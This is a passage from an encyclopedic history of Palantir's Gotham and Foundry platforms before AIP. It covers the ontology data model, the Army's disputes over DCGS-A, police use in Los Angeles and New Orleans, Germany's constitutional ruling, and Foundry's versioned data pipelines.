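# Palantir's Gotham, Foundry and Apollo: the software before AIP

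## Gotham's origins and its model of data, 2003 to 2008

Palantir Technologies is an American company that sells software for joining and analysing an organisation's data. Its first platform, Gotham, serves intelligence agencies, armed forces and police. Foundry came later, for companies and civilian agencies. Apollo delivers updates to both, even on networks with no internet connection. In 2023 the company added AIP (Artificial Intelligence Platform), which connects large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a customer's data and operations. AIP relies on a way of describing data that Palantir's engineers had set down by 2006 for counterterrorism analysts.

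### Evidence in separate systems

An analyst tracing a suspected bomb maker in 2003 might have needed a phone company's call records, an airline's passenger lists and informants' reports. Each typically sat in its own database, with its own search screen, format for names and dates, and list of authorized users. Such databases are called data silos because people can't easily search them together or combine their contents. To learn whether a phone number in one system belonged to a traveller in another, the analyst searched both and compared the results by eye.

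In the registration statement it filed in 2020 before listing its shares, Palantir described soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan mapping insurgent networks by hand. It put much of the blame on how institutions buy software, saying that each new single-purpose tool adds another silo. Palantir has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells software, but Washingtonian's *Killer App* (2012) supports much of it, reporting that the FBI and the National Security Agency wasted billions on custom-built systems. The article also lists obstacles that no program could have removed before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The law restricted how the FBI and CIA worked cases together, regulations limited access to information on Americans, and officials had career reasons to guard their territory. Because some silos were deliberate, software that pooled all the data would have been illegal in places and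 unwelcome in most others.

In January 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness, a project to search official databases and private ones, such as airline bookings and credit-card records, for signs of terrorism. Its head, the retired admiral John Poindexter, planned to encrypt information about Americans and put legal controls on the analysts. The project closed in 2003 amid a national debate over its aims and Poindexter's part in the Iran-Contra affair. Soon afterwards, Palantir's founders went to Poindexter for advice and showed him an early mock-up. Their company would collect no data of its own, as it has insisted ever since, and customers would load the data they already held.

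### From PayPal to the intelligence agencies

Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen, Joe Lonsdale and Nathan Gettings founded Palantir in 2003 (some accounts give 2004). Thiel had co-founded PayPal, the online payment company, and the idea for Palantir came from PayPal's efforts to stop fraud. Banks and card companies relied on algorithms that flagged known patterns of theft, but thieves worked out what triggered the flags and changed their habits. According to Washingtonian, PayPal's engineers instead wrote software for human investigators, many of them former police officers, who could use it to sift transactions quickly and map the connections among suspects. Fortune later gave a nearly opposite account, in which Palantir began as an antifraud algorithm at PayPal.

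Thiel paid for a prototype in 2004. Gettings, a PayPal engineer, built it with Cohen and Lonsdale, who had come from Stanford. Venture capital firms turned the founders down, but one investor pointed them to In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. Cohen and another founder spent eight weeks preparing a version to show In-Q-Tel, and Cohen later admitted that a prototype made so fast relies on "fireworks" to hide what is unfinished. In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million, a small part of the nearly $40 million that, by Karp's account, investors spent before Palantir earned anything.

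In-Q-Tel's introductions to working intelligence analysts mattered more than its money. The analysts tried the software and complained about it, and the founders took notes, flew home to Palo Alto, changed the program and came back. This went on for two years by some accounts and three by Washingtonian's, and Karp estimates there were more than 300 meetings. The analysts wanted to search their own databases and to know what colleagues elsewhere had. Their agencies needed to keep classified material, such as an interrogation summary, from anyone without the right clearance.

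Palantir released Gotham in 2008, after Karp had held it back for a year as unready. The date of the first sale is less clear. Washingtonian reported that the company had no government contract going into mid-2008, but *The seer and the seen* (Iliadis and Acker, 2022) found 940 Palantir contracts in the federal procurement database, dated from 2007 to 2021. Early sales were small. In fiscal year 2008 the company booked nearly $1.2 million through federal schedules, contracts that let agencies buy without a lengthy tender.

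### Keeping the judgement with the analyst

Palantir turned PayPal's lesson into a doctrine. In *Why We Built Palantir*, Lonsdale recalled that "man-machine symbiosis" was at the front of discussions when he recruited the first employees. Computers would integrate and organise data from thousands of sources, and people would supply intuition and judgement. Lonsdale was a founder writing some 17 years later, and company blog posts from 2007 are better evidence because Palantir published them before it had much of a product to defend. *Programming Insight* (Udekwu, 2017), a doctoral dissertation on Palantir's software, drew on several of them.

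The engineers took their theory from J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computing pioneer who published *Man-Computer Symbiosis* in 1960. Licklider distinguished the clerical side of thinking, such as looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs, from the decisions it supports. He thought a computer should take over the clerical work and shorten the time between decisions. Palantir's engineers spoke of reducing "friction" between analyst and machine. Their favourite example was a 2005 chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs running four chess programs on three laptops beat both a purpose-built chess computer and a grandmaster with computer help.

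The chess story supports their view less than they wanted, because a chess player learns within hours whether a plan was sound and the rules never change, while an analyst who wrongly connects two people may never find out. Udekwu's deeper objection is that the word "friction" implies the computer only helps or hinders a thought the analyst would have had anyway. Yet an analyst forms a hunch while looking at a particular arrangement of people, calls and payments on a screen, and somebody designed the software to show them as separate items with lines between them. Udekwu prefers the account of Douglas Engelbart, another computing pioneer, who held that a person and a tool together produce a kind of reasoning that neither has alone. On that view, Palantir did leave the conclusion to the analyst, but its data model had already determined what kinds of thing the analyst could see. Palantir's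 engineers may not have disagreed, since they called data modelling the central hard problem in helping analysts.

### How the ontology works

Palantir calls its data model an "ontology". Iliadis and Acker explain that information scientists use the word for a formal set of terms and relationships that keeps labels consistent across different groups of people and machines. Palantir uses it for a customer's own list of the kinds of things its data describes, with their attributes and relationships. A thing, such as a person or a vehicle, is called an object, its attributes are properties, and a relationship between two objects is a link.

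A family of patents, first filed on 20 November 2006, describes the mechanism in detail. *Creating data in a data store using a dynamic ontology* (Jain, McGrew and Gettings, 2017), a later member of that family, begins by criticizing ordinary relational databases. These keep data in tables, and their designers fix the schema, the plan of tables and relationships, when they create the database. If an agency with tables for people and phone calls obtains a register of boats, a database administrator has to add tables and connect them to the old ones, which can disrupt the whole system. This is a bigger problem for an intelligence unit than for a payroll office, because the unit does not know what its next source will contain.

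The patented design stores the list of types as data, and an authorised user can edit it at any time through a form, without redesigning the database. To add vehicles, the user opens an editor, creates an object type called "Vehicle", bases it on the general type "Entity" (any person, place or thing) and picks an icon.

The user then defines property types. Each holds text, a number, a date or some combination, so "Name" can have a first-name part and a last-name part. The user also declares which object types a property can apply to. A Social Security number, for example, can belong to a person but not to a business. The user can add search words to a property, so that a search for "home" finds addresses.

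Raw data rarely arrives in the right form, so each property type has one or more parser definitions, which are rules for recognising a piece of text and cutting it into parts. One rule might accept "Smith, Jane" and store "Smith" as the last name and "Jane" as the first. It would reject "Smith Jane" because the comma is missing, so the user writes a second rule for that format. A rule can be a regular expression (a compact pattern for matching text) or a small program. The software tries each rule in turn until one fits.

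A validator then checks the parsed value before the software stores it. For a US state, the validator could be a list of two-letter postal codes, and for a number, it could be a pattern that allows only digits. An address in the right format would still fail if its state were "ZZ", which is not a real state.

To load a file, the software uses a mapping, which records that each row describes, say, a person, and that certain columns hold the parts of a name. The software reads a row, parses and checks each field, and creates the properties. It then creates an object of the right type, attaches the properties and writes the result to the database. When no rule fits a value, the software either raises an error or discards the property. Discarding it seems a doubtful choice for an investigation, because nothing in the finished object shows that the source contained more.

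A small invented example shows the result. Three records reach an agency in three different formats:

| Invented record | Persons | Event | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company: A. Doe called P. Roe, 2 March, 21:14 | A. Doe, P. Roe | Call | Doe made it, Roe received it |
| Airline: DOE/ANNA, Lisbon to Oslo, 4 March | Anna Doe | Flight | Doe was a passenger |
| Informant: "Anna Doe met Paul Roe in Oslo on the 5th" | Anna Doe, Paul Roe | Meeting | Doe and Roe both attended |

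The first two records are rows of fields, which parsers can handle. The third is prose, and an analyst would probably mark up the names and the meeting by hand. The database then holds five person objects, because nothing has yet identified "A. Doe" and "Anna Doe" as the same woman. Deciding that they are the same and merging them is called entity resolution, and Gotham gave analysts search and merge tools for it. The merges leave two persons and three events, joined by five links. An analyst who opens Anna Doe now sees a call, a flight and a meeting within four days. If "A. Doe" was actually her brother Andrew, the merge has attributed his activity to her and created a false pattern.

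Changing the ontology is easy in this design, but building a good one takes work, because somebody has to choose the types, write the parsers and map every source. Some current and former officials complained to Washingtonian in 2012 that Palantir's software needed a lot of time up front to get information into a usable format and struggled with extremely large databases. Jain and colleagues leave open what happens to existing values when a user deletes or narrows a type.

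Patents show which designs a company wanted to protect, but they are weaker evidence of what customers received. Jain and colleagues introduce many features with the words "in an embodiment", a standard patent phrase that avoids committing to a particular design, and their claims cover objects and properties but not links. Iliadis and Acker, who analysed 155 Palantir patents, read them as showing how the firm "plans, imagines, and speaks about its surveillance capabilities". Two other sources give more direct evidence of the product, though neither establishes what the 2008 release contained. The 2017 patent cites Palantir's 2010 manuals for Kite, a tool for extracting and transforming data, so a tool of this kind existed by then. In 2020 Palantir described an ontology of objects, properties and relationships that customers could adapt as their business changed, often starting from a ready-made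 one that the company supplied.

### Sources and permissions on each value

After the merges, the object for Anna Doe holds material from a phone company, an airline and an informant. These sources differ in reliability, and the agency will not want everyone to see the informant's material. Palantir therefore kept information about reliability and access with each individual value.

The first kind is provenance, the recorded history of where a piece of data came from and how it was changed. Palantir's 2020 registration statement describes software that traces each piece of data to its source, so a user can tell a trusted system's entry from a colleague's addition or an unvetted report. An analyst who doubts the record of the Oslo meeting can see that its only source is one informant. Foundry later kept similar histories for whole datasets.

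The second is the access restriction, which has two layers. A classification marking admits only users with the matching clearance. Discretionary controls then grant particular people or groups access to particular sources, so a whole department may hold the clearance while only a few of its members can open the informant's reports. When one of those few opens Anna Doe, they see the call, the flight and the meeting. An analyst without access to the reports doesn't see the meeting, and might well close the case even after working carefully through everything on the screen. The restrictions also carry over from source data to any analysis that users share.

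Gotham's access controls seem to date from before Palantir's first sale. Washingtonian traced them to the early meetings with analysts, after which Palantir built an index that checked each data point against the user's clearances. The index also produced an audit trail of what each user had read or modified. The magazine's account relies on interviews with the founders, but it is consistent with what the agencies needed.

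How much the controls protect the people in the database depends on the customer, which sets the permissions. If an agency's rules let every officer read every file, the software will allow it and record each reading in an audit trail, which supervisors may or may not check. Lonsdale calls Palantir "the most sophisticated privacy engine in the world". When Washingtonian asked what would stop an intelligence agency from switching the protections off, Karp replied that it would take a "world-class software team". The magazine pointed out that the National Security Agency had one. An agency hardly needs to switch the protections off, though, because it can loosen the permissions instead.

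## Gotham in military, intelligence and police work, 2008 to 2023

The most detailed public view of Gotham in daily use is a guide for California police officers. A fusion centre, an office where local, state and federal agencies pool information, released the guide after Haskins (2019) requested the centre's Palantir records in *Palantir, NCRIC (Northern California Regional Intelligence Center)*. The centre serves northern California, but the guide's worked searches use records of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the county sheriff. According to Vice's *Revealed* (2019), 21 of the guide's 29 pages carry a 2016 copyright notice and the other eight have no date.

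### From a licence plate to a person

A detective who has the licence plate of a car seen leaving a robbery starts the search in the Graph, the part of Gotham that shows objects joined by lines. Criminal Legal News' *Palantir secret user manual for police officers* reproduces the steps. The detective has to type a reason into a "Search Purpose" field, then enters the plate and searches both forces' records at once. The search returns every matching vehicle record, whether it came from a crime report, an arrest, a citation or a field interview (a card that an officer fills in after stopping someone). Clicking Import puts the selected records on the Graph.

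If six officers each wrote a report on the same car, it may now appear as six records. The detective checks that each record describes the right vehicle, removes any that don't, and clicks Resolve to merge the rest into one object. The detective can then right-click that object and choose SearchAround to see the people whom either force's reports connect with the car.

Those people may be duplicates too. The Histogram panel counts how many of the selected records share a name, a birth date or an identifying number. The advice is to start with Social Security or driver's licence numbers, read the records, and then merge the matches. The detective can then run SearchAround again from the merged person to find other events and people.

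One example screen in the guide shows 2,850,899 entities, including 1,451,566 vehicles and 1,346,598 persons. The guide does not identify the agency whose records these are. Nobody could cross-check that many records by hand, which is a good argument for the software. But with so many records, a search on a common name will also return many people other than the one sought.

A wrong merge, like the one that could have linked Anna Doe to her brother's phone call, also affects later searches. SearchAround on the combined record returns both people's relatives and cars, and the next officer has no particular reason to doubt the results. A reader could use the recorded sources to separate the two people, but would first have to suspect a mistake.

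Weak links cause a less obvious problem. A person may be linked to a car because they were driving it, witnessed a crash, or sold it years ago and the register is out of date. Each additional link adds another chance of error. If nine links in ten are correct and the errors are independent, all three links in a chain will be correct only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### From analysis to operations

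By 2020 Gotham did more than help analysts reconstruct events. In its registration statement that year, Palantir described Gaia, a live map for planning and following operations; Forward, which let people use Gotham on laptops with no connection to a central server; and Ava, which automatically searched the data for connections and alerted analysts to them. Ava changed the division of labour that Palantir's founders had preached, because the software now suggested connections and the analyst checked them. This makes wrongly merged records a bigger problem, since an automatic search follows false links as readily as true ones.

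Intelligence agencies rarely publish their opinions of such tools, but *SDSG Integrated Analytics Workshop* (2011), a set of notes marked secret, records a meeting that considered Palantir alongside another tool, Mamba. The participants liked how easily analysts could share knowledge and move from one item to the next. They worried about high volumes of data, and about analysts following so many paths that they lost sight of the original question. These are impressions without measurements to support them, but the complaint about volume matches what officials told Washingtonian a year later.

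### The Army's tests of Palantir and its own system

The American military left a fuller record, mostly because people inside it disagreed about Palantir. The Army had built its own intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), but units in Afghanistan kept asking for Palantir, chiefly to trace the networks planting roadside bombs. Nextgov's *Army greenlights controversial intelligence system* (2012) reported that officials had counted 13 requests. The Washington Times (2012) obtained correspondence in which an intelligence officer in the 82nd Airborne Division wrote to superiors that "Palantir actually works".

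In February 2012 the Army's chief of staff, General Raymond Odierno, ordered the Army Test and Evaluation Command to assess Palantir. Its testers surveyed soldiers in Afghanistan and wrote a 50-page report in April that generally praised the software and recommended more of it, along with formal training. The command then withdrew the report, and recipients were ordered to destroy their copies. A version dated May left out the two recommendations, as well as a paragraph about searching several databases at once.

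An Army investigation found no improper influence. But according to The Washington Times, its 71-page report shows that on 12 May an official in the intelligence directorate, which backed DCGS-A, complained to the test command about the recommendation to supply Palantir servers. The next day its executive officer wrote that he was rescinding the command's April report. The Army told TheBlaze (2014) that the rewrite was meant to reflect Palantir's strengths and weaknesses properly. Representative Duncan Hunter, a former Marine officer, didn't believe this explanation. The timing looks bad for the Army, but even the April version was mainly evidence that soldiers liked the software, since a survey of users can't show how many bombs they would have found with other software.

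DCGS-A had a much harder test in May and June 2012, when a brigade at Fort Stewart, Georgia, ran it in field conditions. In its report *DCGS-A*, the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), rated the system not effective, not suitable and not survivable against cyberattack. Most of the intelligence was classified Secret, but the software for combining it sat in a top-secret enclosure behind wire and guards, so people had to keep walking in and out. Server reboots or failures interrupted operators about every eight hours. After the Army removed the top-secret part, DOT&E judged the system at least as good as what soldiers already had.

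The Army had a user survey of Palantir and a field test of DCGS-A, but no experiment that tested both on the same task. Pentagon officials discussed a comparison in December 2012. Nearly a year later, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System*, the Army and the testers still hadn't agreed on what the comparison should include.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the dispute in a restricted report in June 2013. *Special Forces, Marines Embrace Palantir Software* (2013) quoted the GAO's finding that users considered Palantir "a highly effective system" and easy to use. The military had spent about $35 million on Palantir and about $6 billion on the Distributed Common Ground System across all the services, out of an estimated total of $10.6 billion for that system.

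The gap in cost is less damning than it looks. According to The Washington Times (2013), an Army general said Palantir performed 8 to 10 percent of the functions required of DCGS-A. A tool for following links is easier to make pleasant to use than a system that must also handle weather, terrain and sensor feeds. The Army also objected that Palantir organised its data differently, so the two systems could not readily exchange it. Special Operations Command had worked around this by having users export data from one system and import it into the other. The auditors called this workaround user-friendly but agreed that the systems were not fully interoperable.

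### The lawsuit over commercial software

In December 2015 the Army invited bids for the next version of DCGS-A. It wanted one contractor to design, develop and integrate the whole system over six years. Palantir didn't offer that service and argued that the Army should buy an existing data platform first, then hire others to add what was missing.

A 1994 law favours that approach. It requires agencies to research the market and use the results to determine whether a commercial product meets their needs, or could if the product were modified or the agency reasonably modified its requirements. Palantir protested first to the GAO, which also hears contract disputes, and lost. In *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016), the GAO accepted the Army's view that a single contractor should bear the risk of making all the parts work together, and noted that Palantir did not claim to meet every requirement.

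Palantir then sued and won. In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Army had acted arbitrarily and barred it from going ahead until it complied with the law. The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction in a 2018 decision of the same name. Its reasoning depended on the Army's paperwork. Two studies, from July 2014 and July 2015, had recommended combining commercial software with custom development. The Army's own market research report, also from July 2015, concluded that the Army could not buy the development effort as a commercial product, but gave almost no explanation. The government issued a fuller justification on 1 July 2016, one day after Palantir filed suit.

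Palantir had also tried to show that Gotham did what DCGS-A was meant to do at much lower cost, according to Defense News' *Judge rules in favor of Palantir in lawsuit against US Army*. Neither court decided whether it did, so the case does not prove that Gotham was better, although it is sometimes cited as proof. Federal News Network reported that the appeal judges stressed they were not ordering the Army to buy Palantir's product, only to consider commercial products seriously.

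### Palantir's software under test

In 2018, Palantir and the defence contractor Raytheon finally competed directly to supply a replacement system at battalion level. The Army collected performance data in August, held another event in October, and then had operational units use both candidates at Fort Bliss, Texas. Palantir won the contract in 2019. DOT&E reported that users found the new system user-friendly and useful, but had too little training to work it properly into their missions. The August data were too poor to characterise either candidate's performance, although the testers thought the other events made up for this well enough to support a decision.

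Palantir reported $51.9 million of Army revenue from 2008 to September 2018 and $134.5 million from October 2018 to June 2020, roughly sixteen times as much per month.

Palantir's next Army system went less smoothly. It was meant to replace the DCGS-A data warehouse and take in intelligence from hundreds of sources. The Army planned a realistic field test for June 2021, but the system was immature and the testers weren't ready, so the program office ran a laboratory test on a small sample instead. Analysts at several sites used the software in September and October 2022, but DOT&E still could not tell whether its intelligence products were accurate or complete. A year later DOT&E wrote that the analytic tools "may work effectively if the intelligence database is adequate", but the test had shown that the system had limited ability to load data from the required sources.

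The Army was partly to blame because it lacked the people and procedures to manage the data and, despite advice dating from 2014, had no automated way to measure performance. The results still fit the earlier record quite well. Analysts generally liked Palantir's software once it held the data they needed, but getting the data in was the hard part.

### What Gotham changed in Los Angeles

The LAPD began using Palantir in 2011. The best independent account of what followed is by the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the department for two and a half years. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne 2017) draws on interviews and observations with 75 people, 31 of whom she interviewed again. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, shadowed analysts, and interviewed Palantir staff. Some divisions adopted the new tools during her fieldwork, so she could observe their work before and after the change.

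The department's software for predicting where crimes would happen came from another company, PredPol. Brayne thought this kind of predictive policing mostly extended what police already did. She saw larger changes in automatic alerts and in the records the department collected. An officer could draw a boundary on a map in Palantir and get an alert for every new warrant inside it. The department was bringing in records that had nothing to do with crime, such as foreclosures, and people told her of work to add customers' names and phone numbers from pizza chains.

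Palantir's software let the police look up more people. Its network diagrams placed a suspect at the centre, surrounded by siblings, lovers, co-workers and housemates. Brayne calls these people the "secondary surveillance network", because they can be included without having had any contact with the police themselves. Licence-plate cameras added still more people, since they photograph every car that passes.

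The same breadth helped to solve cases. After a series of copper wire thefts at three sites, police used Palantir to search for license plates that cameras had recorded near all three at the relevant times, and found the car. It's hard to object to that search, but it worked only because the cameras had recorded everyone else's plates too.

Biased records were a more serious problem in a programme called LASER, which ranked people by their supposed risk of violence. A person got five points each for a violent criminal history, gang affiliation, a previous handgun arrest, and being on parole or probation. Every police contact, even a stop for jaywalking, added one point. A higher score drew more police attention, which led to more stops. Field interview cards, which recorded those stops, were among the first data the department put into Palantir.

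Jamie Garcia, an activist with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, argued in WABE's *How Data Analysis Is Driving Policing* that contacts with police are simply more likely where more officers patrol. The LAPD replied that arrests had fallen along with crime, so officers must be arresting the right people. That is weak evidence for the software, because the decline had been going on for a generation.

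The LAPD's inspector general examined the results in 2019. In six of 13 LASER zones, violent crime rates were no better than outside the zones. Two police areas had not used the points, and the lists included people already in custody. The department ended LASER that April but kept using Palantir. These findings count against the programme more than against Gotham, which could use only the points and records that officers supplied.

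Brayne studied a single department, chosen because it was at the forefront, and did not measure whether Palantir reduced crime or how often it misled anyone. She also acknowledged that fuller data might make officers rely less on stereotypes. Her later book, according to a review in Jotwell, calls some of the technology "plainly useful" but warns that its overall effect is complicated to measure.

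### Secrecy and safeguards

The main complaint about Palantir's work with the New Orleans police was that nobody had been in a position to object to it. The police began working with the company in 2012, using its software to map gang ties and identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot. Palantir provided the software free, as philanthropy, so the arrangement avoided the usual public procurement. Key city council members did not know about the relationship when Winston (2018) contacted them. James Carville, the political strategist who helped set it up, agreed that the public didn't know, but Palantir had cited the work when selling to another police agency. Two weeks after Winston's article appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement.

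Palantir usually answers such criticism by saying that customers own their data and decide how to use it, and that access limits and audit logs keep users from misusing it. Customers do own and control their data, but that doesn't help the people whose information they have collected. There is little evidence on how well the access limits and audit logs work.

The limited evidence available suggests that access limits can fail. In November 2014 a drug squad sergeant in Long Beach, California, marked a case confidential in Palantir. Someone in the gang division later searched for a licence plate mentioned in the case and could read the entire file, according to emails that Backchannel obtained. The feature existed to prevent this kind of leak, though one incident doesn't show how often such leaks happened.

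How much an audit log reveals depends on what officers type into it. Under the police guide, officers are asked for a case number when they search licence-plate camera records, but for an ordinary search they can give the suspect's name as the purpose. An auditor can then see whom the officer looked up but not why. Haskins had also requested audit records, misuse reports and any studies of accuracy. The fusion centre released what it said it legally could and withheld everything else as exempt.

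Search logs can also cast suspicion on the people searched for. A detective told Brayne that one national system showed him how often other officers had searched for a name, and that he took a high count as a sign of guilt. The police's own cars carried automatic locators, but these were switched off because the union objected.

### The German ruling

In a judgment of 16 February 2023 on laws in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered when police may run such a search at all, a question audit logs do not settle. Police in Hesse were already using hessenDATA, a platform built on Gotham.

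The court accepted that automated analysis can serve a legitimate purpose. But it held that combining records the police already have intrudes on people's right to control information about themselves, beyond the intrusion of the original collection, because the combination can reveal things that no single record did. How serious the intrusion is depends on which data the police may include and what methods they may use. A law that does not limit either must set a high threshold for using the analysis, such as signs of an identifiable danger to someone's life or liberty, but a law that restricts the data and methods can set a lower one.

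The court ruled against both states' laws. They put almost no limit on data or methods, so an analysis could include witnesses, victims and bystanders, and they let police start one without a sufficiently specific danger. The court struck down Hamburg's provision immediately and let Hesse keep using its own, under tighter conditions, until the end of September 2023. It did not ban Palantir's software, and Hesse passed a revised law that summer.

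The dispute then spread to other German states. In July 2025 the Society for Civil Rights, a litigation group, filed a constitutional complaint against the Bavarian law under which police use VeRA, a Palantir system. Police in Baden-Württemberg had signed a contract with Palantir before they had legal authority to use the software, and the state parliament granted that authority in November 2025.

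## Foundry and data integration for companies and civilian agencies, 2014 to 2022

While armies and police forces were adopting Gotham, Palantir was also selling to banks, oil companies and food makers. Its main product for them was Metropolis. *How Palantir made it big on big data* (Mathews, 2025) lists Metropolis and Gotham as the two platforms on sale in 2016. JPMorgan Chase, Hershey and the hedge fund Bridgewater were then using Palantir to detect fraud, study consumers and look for a competitive edge. Palantir later replaced Metropolis with Foundry.

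### Why Palantir built a second platform

Palantir's commercial customers paid for engineers' work as well as software. The company's forward deployed engineers went to customers' offices, connected their data and wrote programs for them. One former engineer, who joined in 2015, recalled in *Reflections on Palantir* that they usually spent three or four days a week on site. Some customers bought a trial of 8 to 12 weeks, and the engineers spent nearly all of it getting permission to see the data.

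Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, similarly said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar and Head of Global Commercial* that Palantir had designed its original product for customers who had already integrated their data, then found that hardly any of them had. The Army had a similar problem years later, when analysts liked the tools but the data was slow to arrive.

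All this labour was expensive. *Inside Palantir, Silicon Valley's Most Secretive Company* (Alden, 2016), which drew on more than 1,000 internal emails and documents, reported some prices above $1 million a month. Coca-Cola turned down a five-year contract that would have cost $18 million in its last year. Nasdaq balked at the monthly price, and Kimberly-Clark wanted to see whether it could do the work more cheaply itself. American Express left after 18 months. A Palantir employee blamed "low-vision" managers there, but admitted in the same email that Palantir had struggled from the first day to make the product stick. In 2015 Palantir collected $420 million in cash and spent more than $500 million.

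Fortune (2016) reported Lonsdale's objection that the article named only three big customers that had left. That's fair, and Alden also found a ten-year, $1.2 billion agreement with BP. But the customers who left or hesitated repeatedly objected to the price, and Palantir couldn't cut it much while each new account needed a team of engineers.

Palantir responded by automating what those engineers kept doing by hand. According to *Reflections on Palantir*, a separate group of product engineers studied the improvised programs and built general tools from them. Magritte brought in data, Contour let people explore it by pointing and clicking, and Workshop let them build simple applications. Palantir eventually let customers use the tools themselves, and the collection became Foundry.

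### When Foundry began

Palantir has given several dates for Foundry's introduction. A company description in *Showcase participants* gives 2014. Palantir's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2020) dates the release to 2016, as does Chapman's *Palantir shares are up big on first day of trading* (2020), but the filing also lists Credit Suisse as using Foundry from 2013. Sankar named 2017 as the year when Foundry had really reached the market and commercial customers moved onto it.

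Most of these dates fit together if they refer to different stages. In October 2015, Palantir filed the patent *History preserving data pipeline* (2016), which covers a central part of the design, so development was under way by then and quite possibly by 2014. General release followed in 2016, and the main migration in 2017. Credit Suisse probably started with an earlier Palantir product, though the date isn't explained in the registration statement.

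### How data moves through Foundry

Data enters Foundry through a connector, a program that reads from an outside system such as the SAP software in which many manufacturers record orders and stock. Connectors can copy data in batches or as a continuous stream, and Foundry can also query some systems without copying their data. Palantir had connectors for dozens of common systems in 2020 and advertised more than 200 in its *Foundry Technical Overview* (2021).

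Foundry stores incoming data in datasets, which are usually tables. An update either succeeds completely or changes nothing. If the connection drops halfway through loading a file of 10,000 part records, nobody sees 5,000 new records mixed with old ones. Each successful update creates a new version and keeps the old one, so a user can look up what a table contained on a past date even if the current version no longer contains it. *History preserving data pipeline system and method* (Brodman, Cuthriell and colleagues, 2016) calls such datasets immutable.

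This helps an auditor, but it makes data harder to erase. According to Palantir's documentation, a delete operation leaves the older data in storage. An organisation that has to erase someone's record therefore also needs a retention policy, a rule for permanently removing old data.

To change live data safely, an engineer creates a branch, a separate working copy that can later be merged. Programmers have long done this with code, using a tool called Git. Palantir extended the method to data by tying each branch of code to a branch of the datasets. An engineer can rewrite the rule for cleaning part numbers, run it on the branch and inspect the results while everyone else uses the live table. If the branch has no copy of some input, Foundry uses another branch's copy. Colleagues can review the change before the engineer merges it.

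Most datasets in a large installation are built from other datasets. One program might join a table of parts to a table of vehicles, and a second might count the results by factory. Foundry records these dependencies as a graph. When an input changes, the software uses the graph to find the out-of-date datasets and rebuilds only those, automatically or on request. It also records the versions of the program and inputs used in each build, according to *Universal data pipeline*, a later patent in the same family.

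Those records let a user trace a figure in a report back through each calculation to its source, a capability called lineage. A tool called Monocle displays the path as a diagram.

The ontology then turns rows into objects, much as in Gotham, so a row in the vehicle table becomes a vehicle object linked to its parts and factory. Staff who have never written code can search these objects or use applications colleagues built on them.

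Finally, a user can act on what they find. An action is a predefined change, such as approving a repair, that authorised people can make to objects. Writeback sends the decision to the system the data came from, so nobody has to type it in again. Palantir described writeback connectors, and applications that both read and changed the ontology's data, in August 2020. It was using the name "Actions" by 2021, when it divided the ontology into "semantics" (objects and relations) and "kinetics" (functions and actions). Palantir's *Ontology building*, part of its current documentation, keeps that division. The features may be older than the documents that describe them.

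### A corrected record and a recall

Palantir explained the purpose of this with the example of an unsafe airbag. A serial number in a parts database is of little use by itself to a safety engineer deciding on a recall, who also needs to know who supplied the airbag, which version it is, and which other vehicles have it.

Suppose that airbag 101 fails, and that it is a version 2 part. The manufacturer decides to recall every car with a version 2 airbag from that supplier. Then the supplier discovers that it mislabelled airbag 103 and sends a corrected file. The serial numbers and cars here are invented:

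| Airbag | Car | Version in first file | Version in corrected file | On the recall list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | K | 2 | 2 | Before and after |
| 102 | L | 2 | 2 | Before and after |
| 103 | M | 3 | 2 | Only after |
| 104 | N | 3 | 3 | Never |

The connector loads the corrected file as a new version of the supplier dataset. Foundry follows the graph and identifies two outdated datasets: the joined table of airbags and cars, and the recall list built from it. It rebuilds both but not unrelated datasets, such as paint orders. Car M now appears on the list. To see why, an engineer can trace the entry to the supplier's second file and compare it with the first.

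The engineer might also suspect that the supplier's version 3 airbags are faulty. They can widen the rule on a branch and see that the recall would then include car N, without changing the list that dealers are using. Once the engineer approves the recall through an action, writeback can mark the cars in the manufacturer's service system.

The supplier's file is the weak point. If the correction is wrong, Foundry will still spread it to every dependent table. If a garage fitted a replacement airbag without recording it, rebuilding the tables will not identify that car. This is why Palantir's quality-management product for carmakers draws on part replacements, warranty claims and fault codes read by dealers, as well as factory and supplier records.

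### What Foundry shared with Gotham

Gotham and Foundry both had an ontology, recorded where data came from, and enforced permissions that followed the data into later analyses. They differed mostly in the work they were built for. A Gotham analyst typically starts with a person or a licence plate and follows the links from there. A manufacturer using Foundry wants the same calculation to run correctly every night for years, so versions, branches and builds matter much more in Foundry.

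The division between Foundry for companies and Gotham for government was never strict. In 2020 all of Palantir's commercial customers and several government ones used Foundry, while some banks used Gotham to investigate fraud. Sankar later described Gotham as sitting on top of Foundry, so by then the military product relied partly on the commercial one.

### Machine-learning models before 2023

Foundry could also manage machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from past data to make predictions. Customers could train a model inside the platform or bring in one from elsewhere. Palantir said that during the pandemic some customers ran DELPHI, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and CHIME, from the University of Pennsylvania, alongside their own models.

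Foundry treated a model much like a dataset, keeping versions of it along with its inputs, assumptions and performance measures. A carmaker with a model for predicting airbag faults could test a new version on a branch, or on 1 percent of the relevant data, before relying on it. The carmaker could also keep checking the model against incoming data and retrain it when its predictions got worse.

By 2021, a feature called Model Objectives let users compare models for the same task. Palantir also connected models to the ontology, so an application could show a predicted fault rate alongside a vehicle's other data. This is convenient, but users need to be able to tell predictions from measurements when both appear on the same screen. The record of inputs and performance can help users who consult it.

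### From labour to product

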